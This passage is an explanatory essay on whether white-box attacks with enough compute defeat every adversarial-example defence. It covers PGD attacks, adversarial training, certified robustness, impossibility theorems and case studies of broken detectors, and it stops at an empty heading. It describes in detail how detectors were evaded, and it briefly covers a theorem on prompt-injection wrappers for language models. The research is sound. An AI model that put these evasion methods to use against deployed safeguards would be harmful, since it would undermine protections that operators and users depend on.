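# Do white-box attacks with enough compute defeat every defence against adversarial examples?

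## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. In the usual case, an attacker takes a photograph that a neural network classifies correctly and shifts its colour values by amounts too small for a person to notice. The network then gives the altered image a different label, often with high confidence. The problem is older than deep learning. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues noted that spammers could get past simple filters by adding "good words" to their emails. In 2012 and 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues demonstrated the first attacks that follow a model's gradients, and Christian Szegedy and colleagues soon showed that deep image networks fail in the same way. Another group later 3D-printed a toy turtle with a texture that made a Google classifier label it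 a rifle.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that few of the many proposed defences had withstood attacks designed specifically against them. Many people in the field conclude from this that an attacker who knows the whole system and has enough computing power will beat any defence. This claim combines two statements, which need quite different evidence. The first is that almost every input has another input near it that the network gets wrong. The second is that someone with enough resources will find that input.

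### The rules of the attack

A claim that a defence works or fails needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, the defender's claim either cannot be falsified or can be contradicted by any experiment.

Attacks are usually untargeted, meaning the attacker tries to get any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder, so a promise of safety against untargeted attacks is stronger than one against targeted attacks.

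An altered input $x'$ counts only if $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$, where $D$ measures its distance from the original input $x$ and $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is the perturbation bound. For images, the most common distance is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single colour value. A bound of 8/255 means that each red, green and blue value may change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another common choice, the $\ell_2$ norm, measures straight-line distance and lets the attacker concentrate most of the change in a few pixels.

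Researchers don't expect real attackers to obey such a bound. Carlini and colleagues call this threat model highly limited, but defend it because it is precise enough to study scientifically and because a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail under looser rules. The bound also determines which attacks count as breaking a defence. If a defender claims resistance to $\ell_2$ changes of size up to 1.5, researchers may learn something useful from an attack that uses another distance, but that attack does not break the defence because the claim doesn't cover it.

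In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and the full design of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) makes one exception for defences that use randomness, where the attacker knows how the defence draws its random numbers but not which ones will come up. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which allows a secret key but no secret algorithm. Carlini and colleagues say a secret is legitimate only if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker who queries the system can't extract it. A fixed random vector added to the network's output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

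White-box access deliberately favours the attacker. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) says it is popular because it permits strong attacks, which measure a defence's robustness most accurately.

If an attacker may change an image without limit, the claim is trivially true, because the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Even a finite bound can be too large. If every colour value may move by 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this to dismiss an earlier result of 70% accuracy at a bound of 0.7, which could only mean that the attack had been too weak. The claim is worth debating only for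 bounds at which a human can still easily see the correct answer.

### The attack as a search for high loss

Training a classifier requires a loss, a number that is small when the network gives high probability to the correct label and large when it does not. Training adjusts the weights to push the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to push the loss up:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta), y) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

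Here $f$ is the network, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the loss and $\delta$ (delta) the change to the input. The condition on the right keeps every entry of $\delta$ between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$, so the allowed region is a box around the original image with one dimension for each colour value.

The standard way to search this box is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The attacker climbs, so "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.) In the notation of Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, lightly adapted, each step is

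$$\delta^{(i+1)} = P_B\left(\delta^{(i)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta^{(i)}), y)\right)\right)$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- $\delta^{(i)}$ is the change after $i$ steps. It starts at zero or at a random point in the box.
- $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It holds one number per colour value, giving how fast the loss rises as that value goes up.
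- $\mathrm{sign}$ throws away the sizes and keeps only the directions, +1 for up and −1 for down.
- $\alpha$ (alpha) is the step size, so every colour value moves by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
- $P_B$ is the projection. Any entry that has gone past $\epsilon$ returns to $\epsilon$, and likewise on the negative side.

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. A restart is a fresh run from another random starting point. The attack budget for one image is the number of steps times the number of restarts, so 100 steps with 20 restarts require 2,000 gradient computations. Attacks on ordinary networks need far fewer. Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a bound of 4/255, and the median image needed three steps.

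The same formula yields a defence. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker's problem inside the trainer's:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ (theta) is the network's weights, $S$ is the set of allowed changes, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and labels drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation picks weights that keep the loss low even under the worst allowed change. In practice, this means running PGD on the training images at every round and training on the altered versions, which is called adversarial training. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with a bound of 8, both on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

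If the inner maximum were computed exactly, a small loss would guarantee that no allowed change could produce a large one. But PGD only approximates the maximum. The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks inside the box, and a run that climbs one of them does not show how high the others are. Mądry and colleagues argued from experiments with many restarts that the peaks PGD can reach are all about equally high. The guarantee depends on this empirical finding about certain networks.

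### A classifier small enough to solve by hand

A classifier might have three input features with weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.2). It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results to get a score, and predicts class A if the score is positive. The input (0.7, 0.5, 0.5) scores 0.35 − 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.3, so the classifier correctly predicts class A.

To make the score negative, an attacker lowers the first input, raises the second and lowers the third, each by the full bound $\epsilon$. This reduces the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1, so the lowest possible score is $0.3 - \epsilon$.

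With a bound of 0.1, the worst input is (0.6, 0.6, 0.4). Its score is 0.2, which is still class A, so no attack can succeed. PGD with a step size of 0.1 reaches that corner of the box in one step, and projection returns every later step to the same corner. More steps, more restarts or a better algorithm could not bring the score below 0.2.

With a bound of 0.4, the worst input is (0.3, 0.9, 0.1) and its score is −0.1, so an adversarial example exists. PGD with the same step size finds it on the fourth step. The worst input's score changes sign at a bound of 0.3.

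Compute has no effect on the outcome in the first case and very little in the second, because the weights, the input and the bound determine the outcome before any search begins. In a deep network, the gradient varies with the input, so no simple sum gives the worst score and an attacker has to search for it. Even then, an attack can succeed only if an adversarial example exists within the bound, and no amount of compute can change whether one does.

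### What an attack measures and what a proof measures

A network's true robust accuracy on a set of test images is the share of those images that it classifies correctly both unaltered and under every allowed change. This is usually too hard to compute exactly for deep networks, so researchers calculate an upper bound and a lower bound instead.

The number above comes from attacks. A successful attack is conclusive, since anyone can feed the altered image to the network and check the label, but a failed attack proves little. In the linear example with a bound of 0.4, an evaluator who stopped PGD after two steps would see a score of 0.1 and wrongly record the input as robust. Measured robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly after the attacks tried, is therefore an upper bound on the true value. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues had an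 accuracy of 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under a single gradient step, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the gap a name. They write $L(\theta)$ for the average loss under the worst allowed changes and $\hat{L}(\theta, f)$ for the average loss under the changes that a particular attack $f$ actually finds. The difference,

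$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f),$$

is the network's obscurity to that attack. A defence can score well because few adversarial examples exist or because the attack misses them, and the score alone does not tell an observer which. They suggest asking of any new defence whether the evaluation would have detected adversarial inputs had there been any. That is often easier to judge than robustness itself.

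Measured accuracy also depends on how evaluators combine attacks. Suppose one attack fools a model on 40 of 100 images and another fools it on 30 different ones. Reported separately, the attacks suggest accuracies of 60% and 70%. But a real attacker would try both on each image, so the right figure is 30%. Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. both recommend counting an image as misclassified if any attack succeeds on it. Under this method, adding an attack can't raise the measured accuracy.

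The number below comes from proofs. A verifier calculates a limit on how much damage any allowed change could do, and if the correct label still wins at that limit, the image is safe from every attack within the bound, including attacks that nobody has invented. The share of such images is the certified accuracy. It tends to be too low because most verifiers use limits that are cruder than the truth. Suppose a lazy verifier treated all three weights in the linear example as if they were 0.5. At a bound of 0.25 the true worst score is 0.05, so the input is robust, but the lazy limit is 0.3 − 0.375 = −0.075 and the verifier issues no certificate. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) treats such cases as false negatives and notes that an incomplete verifier gives no way to count them. Hence

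$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{measured robust accuracy}.$$

Papers use similar terms for different measures of robustness. *Cascading Robustness Verification* uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the verified share of inputs, which is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, a 2023 paper, uses nearly the same phrase for accuracy under a fixed set of attacks, which is an upper bound.

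Certified accuracy is much stronger evidence against the claim than measured accuracy. A measured accuracy of 45% with no certificate is compatible with a true figure anywhere from zero to 45%. A certified accuracy of 40% means that no attack within the threat model can push accuracy on those test images below 40%. Carlini and colleagues note that the proof covers only the images on which someone ran the verifier, not new ones.

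### What "enough compute" can mean

In most experiments, more compute means more steps and more restarts of the same attack. Athalye and colleagues hold that restricting an attacker's computing power artificially is not meaningful. If an attack takes one second against one defence and ten seconds against another, the second defence is no more robust. That seems right for budgets of this size. Carlini and colleagues remark that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. They report that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a bound of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though some have needed a million. They recommend doubling the number of steps to check whether the attack succeeds more often.

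Extra steps can also be useless because plain PGD can get stuck in a loop. It has a fixed step size and no memory, so if it returns to an earlier change $\delta$, it computes the same gradient and repeats the same steps forever. Doldo and colleagues found that this happens often on images that PGD fails to break, typically with the search moving back and forth between points on the surface of the box. Once PGD is in a loop, only a restart, another step size or another algorithm can help.

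"Enough compute" can also mean enough to search the entire allowed region, which is finite on a computer. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colours each, which makes 3,072 values, and with a bound of 8/255 each value can take up to 17 settings. That gives as many as $17^{3072}$ images, or about $10^{3780}$, which is too many to enumerate. Random sampling is also inadequate. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure. A complete verifier avoids enumeration by analysing whole regions at once, and given enough time it either finds an adversarial example or proves that there is none. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, notes that this problem is NP-complete, which in practice means that the known methods can take time that grows exponentially with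 the size of the network. With unlimited compute of this kind, the attacker succeeds exactly when an adversarial example exists.

Attackers may also need to design a new attack, which takes mostly thought rather than compute. Consider a defence that rounds its input before classifying it. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, however many steps it runs. An attacker who understands this can ignore the rounding only when computing the gradient, and may then succeed with an ordinary amount of compute. Researchers say that such a defence has obfuscated gradients, and they call an attack designed around the finished defence an adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will spend as long as it takes to develop the best attack. This is a sound standard for a defender to aim at,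 but no experiment can meet it, because a better attack may exist even if every attack tried so far has failed.

### How much of a fall counts

Athalye and colleagues examined defences from a 2018 conference and reported circumventing six completely and one partially. Testing a claim about "every defence" requires separating these two outcomes. An attack defeats a defence if it pushes accuracy to about zero within the defence's own threat model. A partial break pushes accuracy below the figure the defenders claimed but leaves it well above zero. A drop from 60% to 50%, for example, refutes a paper's claimed accuracy, but it is no evidence that running the attack for longer would bring accuracy to zero.

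The claim has to be limited to defences that are also reasonably accurate on ordinary images, because a classifier that ignores its input can't be defeated by changing the image. For example, if a classifier labels every image "cat" and there are ten equally common classes, it stays 10% accurate under any attack. Something close to this happens in practice. When Mądry and colleagues used PGD to train networks that were too small, some of the networks ended up predicting one fixed class.

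With that proviso, it splits into versions that can be true or false independently:

- **Existence.** For every useful defence, nearly every test image has an adversarial example within the bound. A single useful network with substantial certified accuracy refutes this for its own threat model.
- **More steps and restarts.** A standard attack with a large enough budget drives measured accuracy to about zero. Plotting accuracy against budget tests this directly, and a curve that levels off well above zero counts against it.
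- **Exhaustive search.** A complete verifier would find an adversarial example for nearly every image. In principle this is the existence version again. In practice it also depends on whether the verifier finishes on networks of realistic size.
- **Attack design.** Someone who studies a defence for long enough will find an attack that defeats it. The history of broken defences supports this version most strongly, and only a proof can refute it.
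- **Overstated robustness.** Determined attackers push most defences without a proof below their published figures. This needs only partial breaks, and it could hold even if all the stronger versions failed.

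## Theory: when adversarial examples exist and how hard they are to find

### What unlimited search can settle

An attacker with unlimited time could search for adversarial examples without gradients, by running the network on all of the roughly $10^{3780}$ images that a bound of 8/255 allows around a CIFAR-10 image. The search would either find an adversarial example or prove that none exists, so even unlimited compute can't defeat a network that has none within the bound.

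Nobody can run this search, but the structure of the network allows a much shorter one. Most image networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute $\max(0, z)$. A ReLU is either on, when it passes its input through unchanged, or off, when it outputs zero. Fixing the state of every ReLU turns the network into a linear function, like the three-weight classifier above. Linear programming, a standard method, can then quickly determine whether any allowed input produces both that pattern of states and a wrong label. A network with $k$ ReLUs has at most $2^k$ patterns. Checking them all covers every real-valued input in the box, not only the 17 possible settings of each colour value.

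In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with networks of 300 ReLUs. Such a network has up to $2^{300}$ (about $2 \times 10^{90}$) activation patterns, far too many for a program to try one at a time.

### Why the exact problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues studied the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets one set of linear conditions and produces an output that meets another. They proved that no fast method solves this problem for every ReLU network unless fast methods also exist for a huge family of other search problems, which few computer scientists believe. The search for an adversarial example is a problem of this kind, because every colour value must stay within $\epsilon$ of the original and some wrong label must score at least as high as the right one.

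A proposed answer is easy to check, because it takes only one forward pass. To show that finding one can be hard, Katz and colleagues translated a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with terms $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

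$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))$$

If all three terms are 0, then $y = 0$. If at least one is 1, then $y = 1$, and the ReLU prevents two true terms from counting twice. A "not" is simply $1 - x$. The network adds up the results, and with $m$ clauses the total reaches $m$ only when every clause holds. Anyone who could always decide quickly whether some input brings the total to $m$ could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. (Inputs to a network can also lie between 0 and 1, so the full proof adds more ReLUs to keep them close to one end or the other.)

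NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases. The networks in the proof are logic circuits with weights that encode a puzzle, and networks trained on photographs may be far easier to search. Undefended ones certainly are, since Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three gradient steps per image to attack them. The result matters more for proving robustness than for attacking. One adversarial example is enough to show that a network is vulnerable, but proving that none exists means ruling out every input in the allowed box. Every known method that can do this for all networks takes exponential time on some of them.

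Even so, verification can be easier in practice than in the worst case. Katz and colleagues wrote a program that splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it can't make progress otherwise, and they found that it could ignore many ReLUs. They used it to prove properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. For example, they proved that small changes to certain inputs would not alter the advice. A later section covers how well such complete verifiers now work on image networks.

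### The argument that adversarial examples are unavoidable

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) argued in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* that, for a broad class of problems, geometry alone guarantees that adversarial examples exist.

They start from the fact that in high dimensions, nearly every point is close to any set that fills half the space. If one hemisphere of an ordinary sphere of radius 1 is painted red, the red points and all points within 0.1 of them make up 55% of the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 3,072 dimensions, they make up all but about one 70-millionth of it.

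Images with colour values from 0 to 1 lie in a cube with one dimension per value, so Shafahi and colleagues proved a version for the cube. It assumes three things:

- Images of a class $c$ come from a probability distribution whose density is nowhere more than $U_c$ times that of evenly spread data.
- The classifier gives some label to every point in the cube.
- The label $c$ covers at most half of the cube.

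Then, for a random image from class $c$, the probability that the classifier either mislabels it already or mislabels some point within $\ell_2$ distance $\epsilon$ is at least

$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

Suppose there are ten classes and each fills its own tenth of the cube evenly, so that $U_c = 10$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the formula guarantees an error or an adversarial example for at least 34% of images. With $\epsilon = 1$, it guarantees one for 99.7%. For CIFAR-10, a change of length 1 is less than 2% of the cube's diagonal, which is about 55. No training method or network design can avoid this, because the theorem covers every way of assigning labels to points in the cube.

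In the proof, the points with labels other than $c$ fill at least half of the cube, so the region within $\epsilon$ of them fills almost all of it. An image of class $c$ is safe only if it lies in the small remaining volume. Since the class has a density of at most $U_c$, the probability that an image from it lands there is at most $U_c$ times that volume.

The result is much weaker for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which most image experiments use. At a bound of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. A tighter version in the same paper, which uses the fact that each label covers only a tenth of the cube, guarantees an error or an adversarial example for just 13% of images in the ten-class example. A better proof could not improve the general result much, because some very simple classifiers are hard to attack. For example, a classifier might use a single colour value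 and give one label below 0.5 and another above it. If the images fill the cube evenly, an attacker limited to 8/255 can change the label of only about 6% of them, however many dimensions there are.

Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues, among others, built a related argument on the classifier's ordinary mistakes. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, outlines the argument, which starts with the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, expands that set by $\epsilon$, and measures how much of the data the expanded set contains. For some distributions, even a tiny set expands to contain nearly all the data, which mathematicians call concentration of measure. For example, inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions have a typical length of about 55. If a classifier errs on 1% of them, 99% of them lie within 4.7 of an error, regardless of the shape of the error set.

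### Which premise fails for real images

These theorems are correct, so a defence can escape them only where their assumptions fail. For photographs, the weak assumption is the limit on density. With $\epsilon = 1$, the cube theorem guarantees nothing once $U_c$ passes about 3,400, which is a very low threshold in 3,072 dimensions. If each colour value in a class ranged evenly over 99.7% of its scale instead of all of it, the density would already be about 10,000. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are strongly correlated, which makes the density far higher still.

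Shafahi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. If images lie on a thin surface inside the cube, the density is infinite, so they suggested adding a little random noise to every pixel to give the data some volume. The noise makes $U_c$ finite, but it can still be far too large. For a single image with noise of up to 8/255 in each colour value, $U_c$ is about $10^{3694}$.

A classifier can still be vulnerable when the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. If all the classes shrank together into a slightly smaller cube, someone could rescale that cube and apply the theorem again. A robust classifier also needs the classes to stay apart. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) similarly notes that most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies next to its boundary, but natural images might all sit near the centre, in which case the argument fails.

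Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out what robustness requires of the data. Removing a thin outer layer from a high-dimensional shape removes nearly all of its volume, and the images that a classifier protects must lie inside what remains. For CIFAR-10 and $\ell_2$ changes of length 1, their theorem implies that a classifier can protect nearly all images only if those of at least one class occupy less than one part in $10^{24}$ of the region with that label. (Unhelpfully, the literature also calls this property concentration, although concentration of measure is what makes adversarial examples unavoidable.)

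Small regions do not guarantee a robust classifier, since two classes might share the same one. Pal and colleagues therefore proved a converse under a stronger condition. They showed that a robust classifier exists if each class lies almost entirely in its own region, with a gap of $2\epsilon$ between regions. In one of their examples, one class lies within distance 0.1 of a single point on a sphere, and the other is spread over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary between the two is quite robust to small changes. An attacker who may move points by 0.01 can cause only about 10% of the first class to be misclassified, because its points' distances from the central point are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. This is consistent with the inevitability theorem for the sphere, since the density of the first class has no upper limit.

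Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are concentrated partly from the fact that people classify them robustly. That inference is reasonable, but it means the inferred concentration is not independent evidence that robust classification is possible. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) provide more direct evidence in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For four image datasets, they measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances they found.

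| Dataset | Usual attack bound | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. An attack can't turn two images of different classes into the same image if they are more than twice the attack bound apart, and every figure in the table is above that threshold.

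Yang and colleagues used such a gap to derive a classifier that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. It assigns each input to the nearest class, where a class means the complete set of images that could belong to it. If the gap of 0.212 held for all possible CIFAR-10 images, an attacker could move an image at most 0.031 from its own class. The image would still be at least 0.181 from every other class, so its label would not change.

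But nobody has the complete set of frog pictures, and with a finite training set, a new frog picture may well be closer to a stored ship than to any stored frog. The measured gaps also come from tens of thousands of images in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and rarer pairs of images from different classes could be much closer together. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that such pairs are too rare to appear in the test sets.

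Theory therefore does not establish that every classifier of real images must have adversarial examples. The evidence leans towards robust classifiers existing at the usual bounds, but the theorems that support this don't provide a way to train one. Certificates, which a later section covers, can settle the question for particular networks. Shafahi and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST enlarged to nearly the same number of dimensions, and found CIFAR-10 far easier to attack even after adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater complexity of its images, not to dimension. Their theory suggests that part of the difference is unavoidable, but results from particular trained networks cannot show how large that part is.

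The premises of new impossibility theorems need the same scrutiny. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concerns wrappers, programs that process a prompt before a language model receives it, to stop instructions that an attacker has hidden in the text. It proves that no continuous wrapper that preserves the model's usefulness can eliminate every failure. Continuity is a strong requirement, because a continuous wrapper that leaves all harmless inputs unchanged must also leave inputs on the border of the harmless region unchanged. The theorem does not cover wrappers that treat neighbouring prompts in entirely different ways. Even where it applies, it proves only that some failures remain, which is far weaker than proving that attacks defeat the defence.

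### Defences that rest on a hard problem

Even where adversarial examples exist, an attacker has to find one. Cryptography depends on search problems whose solutions exist but can't be found in time. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a classifier with this kind of protection.

They used digital signatures. A signer has a private key, which produces a short signature for any message, and a public key, which lets anyone check that signature. Forging a signature for a new message without the private key would take an infeasible amount of computation. The construction starts from any classifier that is accurate but vulnerable, and it changes the data as well as the classifier:

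1. Whoever produces an input $x$ creates a fresh pair of keys, signs $x$, and attaches the signature and the public key.
2. An error-correcting code spreads the public key over many bits, so that an attacker can't turn it into a different key without exceeding the perturbation bound.
3. The classifier checks the signature. If it is valid, the classifier labels $x$ as before. If not, it reports tampering.

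An attacker who alters $x$ needs a new signature to match, and can't switch to a key of their own. Any attacker with a realistic amount of time therefore does essentially no better than the classifier's ordinary error rate. The signature is short enough that replacing it fits within the bound, so an attacker with unlimited time can alter $x$, try signatures until one passes, and succeed at least as often as against the original classifier. A 128-bit signature would have about $3 \times 10^{38}$ candidates. If there were no better method than trial and error, trying them all at a trillion per second would take about $10^{19}$ years.

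A second construction always gives a label. It has two classes: inputs with a valid signature belong to one, and all other inputs belong to the other. Attackers with realistic computing power almost never succeed against it, but an attacker with unlimited computing power can force an error half the time, which makes the classifier no better than random guessing.

The classifier contains no secrets, because the public key arrives with each input, so white-box access gives the attacker nothing extra. Provided the cryptography is secure, this defence is a counterexample to the claim if "enough compute" means an amount someone could buy, but an attacker with unlimited compute could defeat it.

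The construction seems unlikely to protect an image classifier, though. All the security comes from the signature, and the classifier itself is as fragile as before. A stop sign, for example, has no signature attached before an attacker puts stickers on it. The bound also counts changed bits, which is a different threat model from small shifts in colour. Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural problems such as image classification allow anything similar.

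They did show that any such defence must contain a search problem that is hard on average. Suppose a classifier is noticeably safer against realistic attackers than against unlimited ones. Someone could then take a random test input and write "there is a nearby input that this classifier mislabels" as a logic puzzle. Many of these puzzles would have solutions that no efficient program could find, and repeating and combining them would give a reliable supply of hard puzzles. Merely making gradients useless does not create such a search problem.

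For some data, no such gap is possible. According to Garg and colleagues, *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) shows this for inputs whose components are all independent of one another. If the bound limits how many components may change, efficient attackers can find adversarial examples that alter only a small share of them. Pixels in photographs are far from independent, so this result does not settle the question for images either.

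### When the defender is short of compute

Computational hardness can also work against the defender. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) constructed a two-class task for which a robust classifier exists, but no efficient learner in the statistical query model can find one. In this model, a learner can query averages over the data but cannot access individual examples. Many common training methods approximately fit this model, but a learner outside it might succeed.

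*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) closed that gap with a standard cryptographic assumption. A pseudo-random generator is a program whose output no efficient algorithm can distinguish from true noise, so an efficient learner can't use any pattern in that output. In the paper's task, the ideal classifier tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves, but learning the task is computationally hard.

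On a task like this, every defence that anyone could train might fail, even against attacks that need little compute. The obstacle would be the compute needed to train a robust classifier, but an observer who saw only the failures could easily conclude that robustness is impossible. Nobody has shown that classifying photographs is such a task. But the possibility limits what a record of failures can prove, since the same record would result if robust classifiers did not exist, if finding them took too much compute, or if researchers had not yet found the right method.

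Garg and colleagues combined the two kinds of hardness by adding their signatures to a task that is hard to learn robustly. No efficient learner can produce a classifier for the resulting task that withstands attackers with unlimited computing power, but a classifier exists that withstands attackers with realistic computing power.

The general theory is still at an early stage. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes robustness for large modern systems as a long way off and the theory for provable guarantees as even further behind. It examines whether accuracy and robustness conflict even for Gaussian data, one of the simplest cases.

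### When both sides have limits

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) compare the two budgets directly in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, using looser rules than usual. The attacker may send any inputs, not just slightly altered ones, and the defender may flag inputs as suspicious. To win, the attacker must cause many errors with inputs that the defender flags about as often as it flags natural ones.

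For every learnable classification task, at least one of the following provably exists: a single attack with a compute budget of about $S$ that beats every defender with a budget well below $\sqrt{S}$, or a defence with a budget of about $S$ whose model is public and which still withstands every attacker with a budget well below $\sqrt{S}$. If $S$ is $10^{20}$ operations, the weaker party has far fewer than $10^{10}$ operations.

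The proof treats the contest as a game in which each side picks a strategy at random from a short list. One side must have the advantage, and its mixture of strategies becomes the attack or the defence. The guarantees are modest. In one setting worked out in the paper, the attack causes errors on at least 10% of inputs, while the defence ensures only that the error rate stays below 25% or that it flags attacks and natural inputs at very slightly different rates. So a large advantage in compute guarantees the attacker a win on some tasks but not all, and the theorem does not cover opponents with similar compute.

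The either-or result depends on each input having one correct label, because a disagreement between two classifiers then reveals an error. The result can fail in generative tasks, where a question can have many good answers. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues constructed a task in which every correct answer must extend a long calculation beyond the point the question reached. An attacker can feed a published model its own answers until the model fails to extend the calculation, then use encryption to disguise the question it failed on as an ordinary one. This attack defeats every published model of limited size. A defender who keeps computing after the question arrives can extend the calculation by the required number of steps and so answer correctly.

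## Case studies of published defences that were broken

Theorists have not settled whether image classifiers can be robust at the usual perturbation bounds, so most people who believe that white-box attacks with enough compute defeat every defence rely on the record of past attacks. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly designed attacks on published defences and found the defences far weaker than their inventors had reported. The strength of this evidence depends on which defences the researchers chose and what was needed to break them.

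### Ten detectors

By 2017, many attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, so researchers turned to detecting them and refusing to classify them, which looked easier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them.

They did not fix a perturbation bound. Their attack looks for the closest image that receives a chosen wrong label, by minimising

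$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x').$$

The first term is the squared distance from the original image. The second, $\ell$, is low when the network gives the label the attacker wants. The attacker searches over values of $c$ to balance the two terms. A useful detector should force the attacker to change the image much more.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was in use. Against a white-box attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

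One of the detectors was a second network trained to tell natural images from adversarial ones. On MNIST, it caught 98% of the images from an attacker who was unaware of it. To get past it, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into a single classifier with an extra class, "adversarial", whose score was highest exactly when the detector would flag the image. An ordinary attack that makes the merged classifier choose one of the real classes must therefore fool both networks. This attack succeeded every time, and the average distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

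The same approach failed on another detector, which switches off random neurons, runs the network 30 times and rejects images on which the runs disagree. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples, and an evaluator who stopped there would have reported a fairly good defence. Carlini and Wagner found that no single value of $c$ worked because the detector's measure of disagreement uses probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude. They then wrote a different loss for this detector. They used the same optimiser throughout the study, and their attacks succeeded because of new loss functions.

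Some of the detectors relied on quirks of the data. One used a statistical difference between natural and adversarial digits that came from the borders of MNIST images, where the original pixels are almost always exactly zero and the attacks had changed them. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. The most successful detector on MNIST compared the network's internal representation of each image with those of the training images. Evading it raised the average distance between original and adversarial images to 3.81, where people begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10, the same method rated the adversarial image as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

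### Nine defences from one conference

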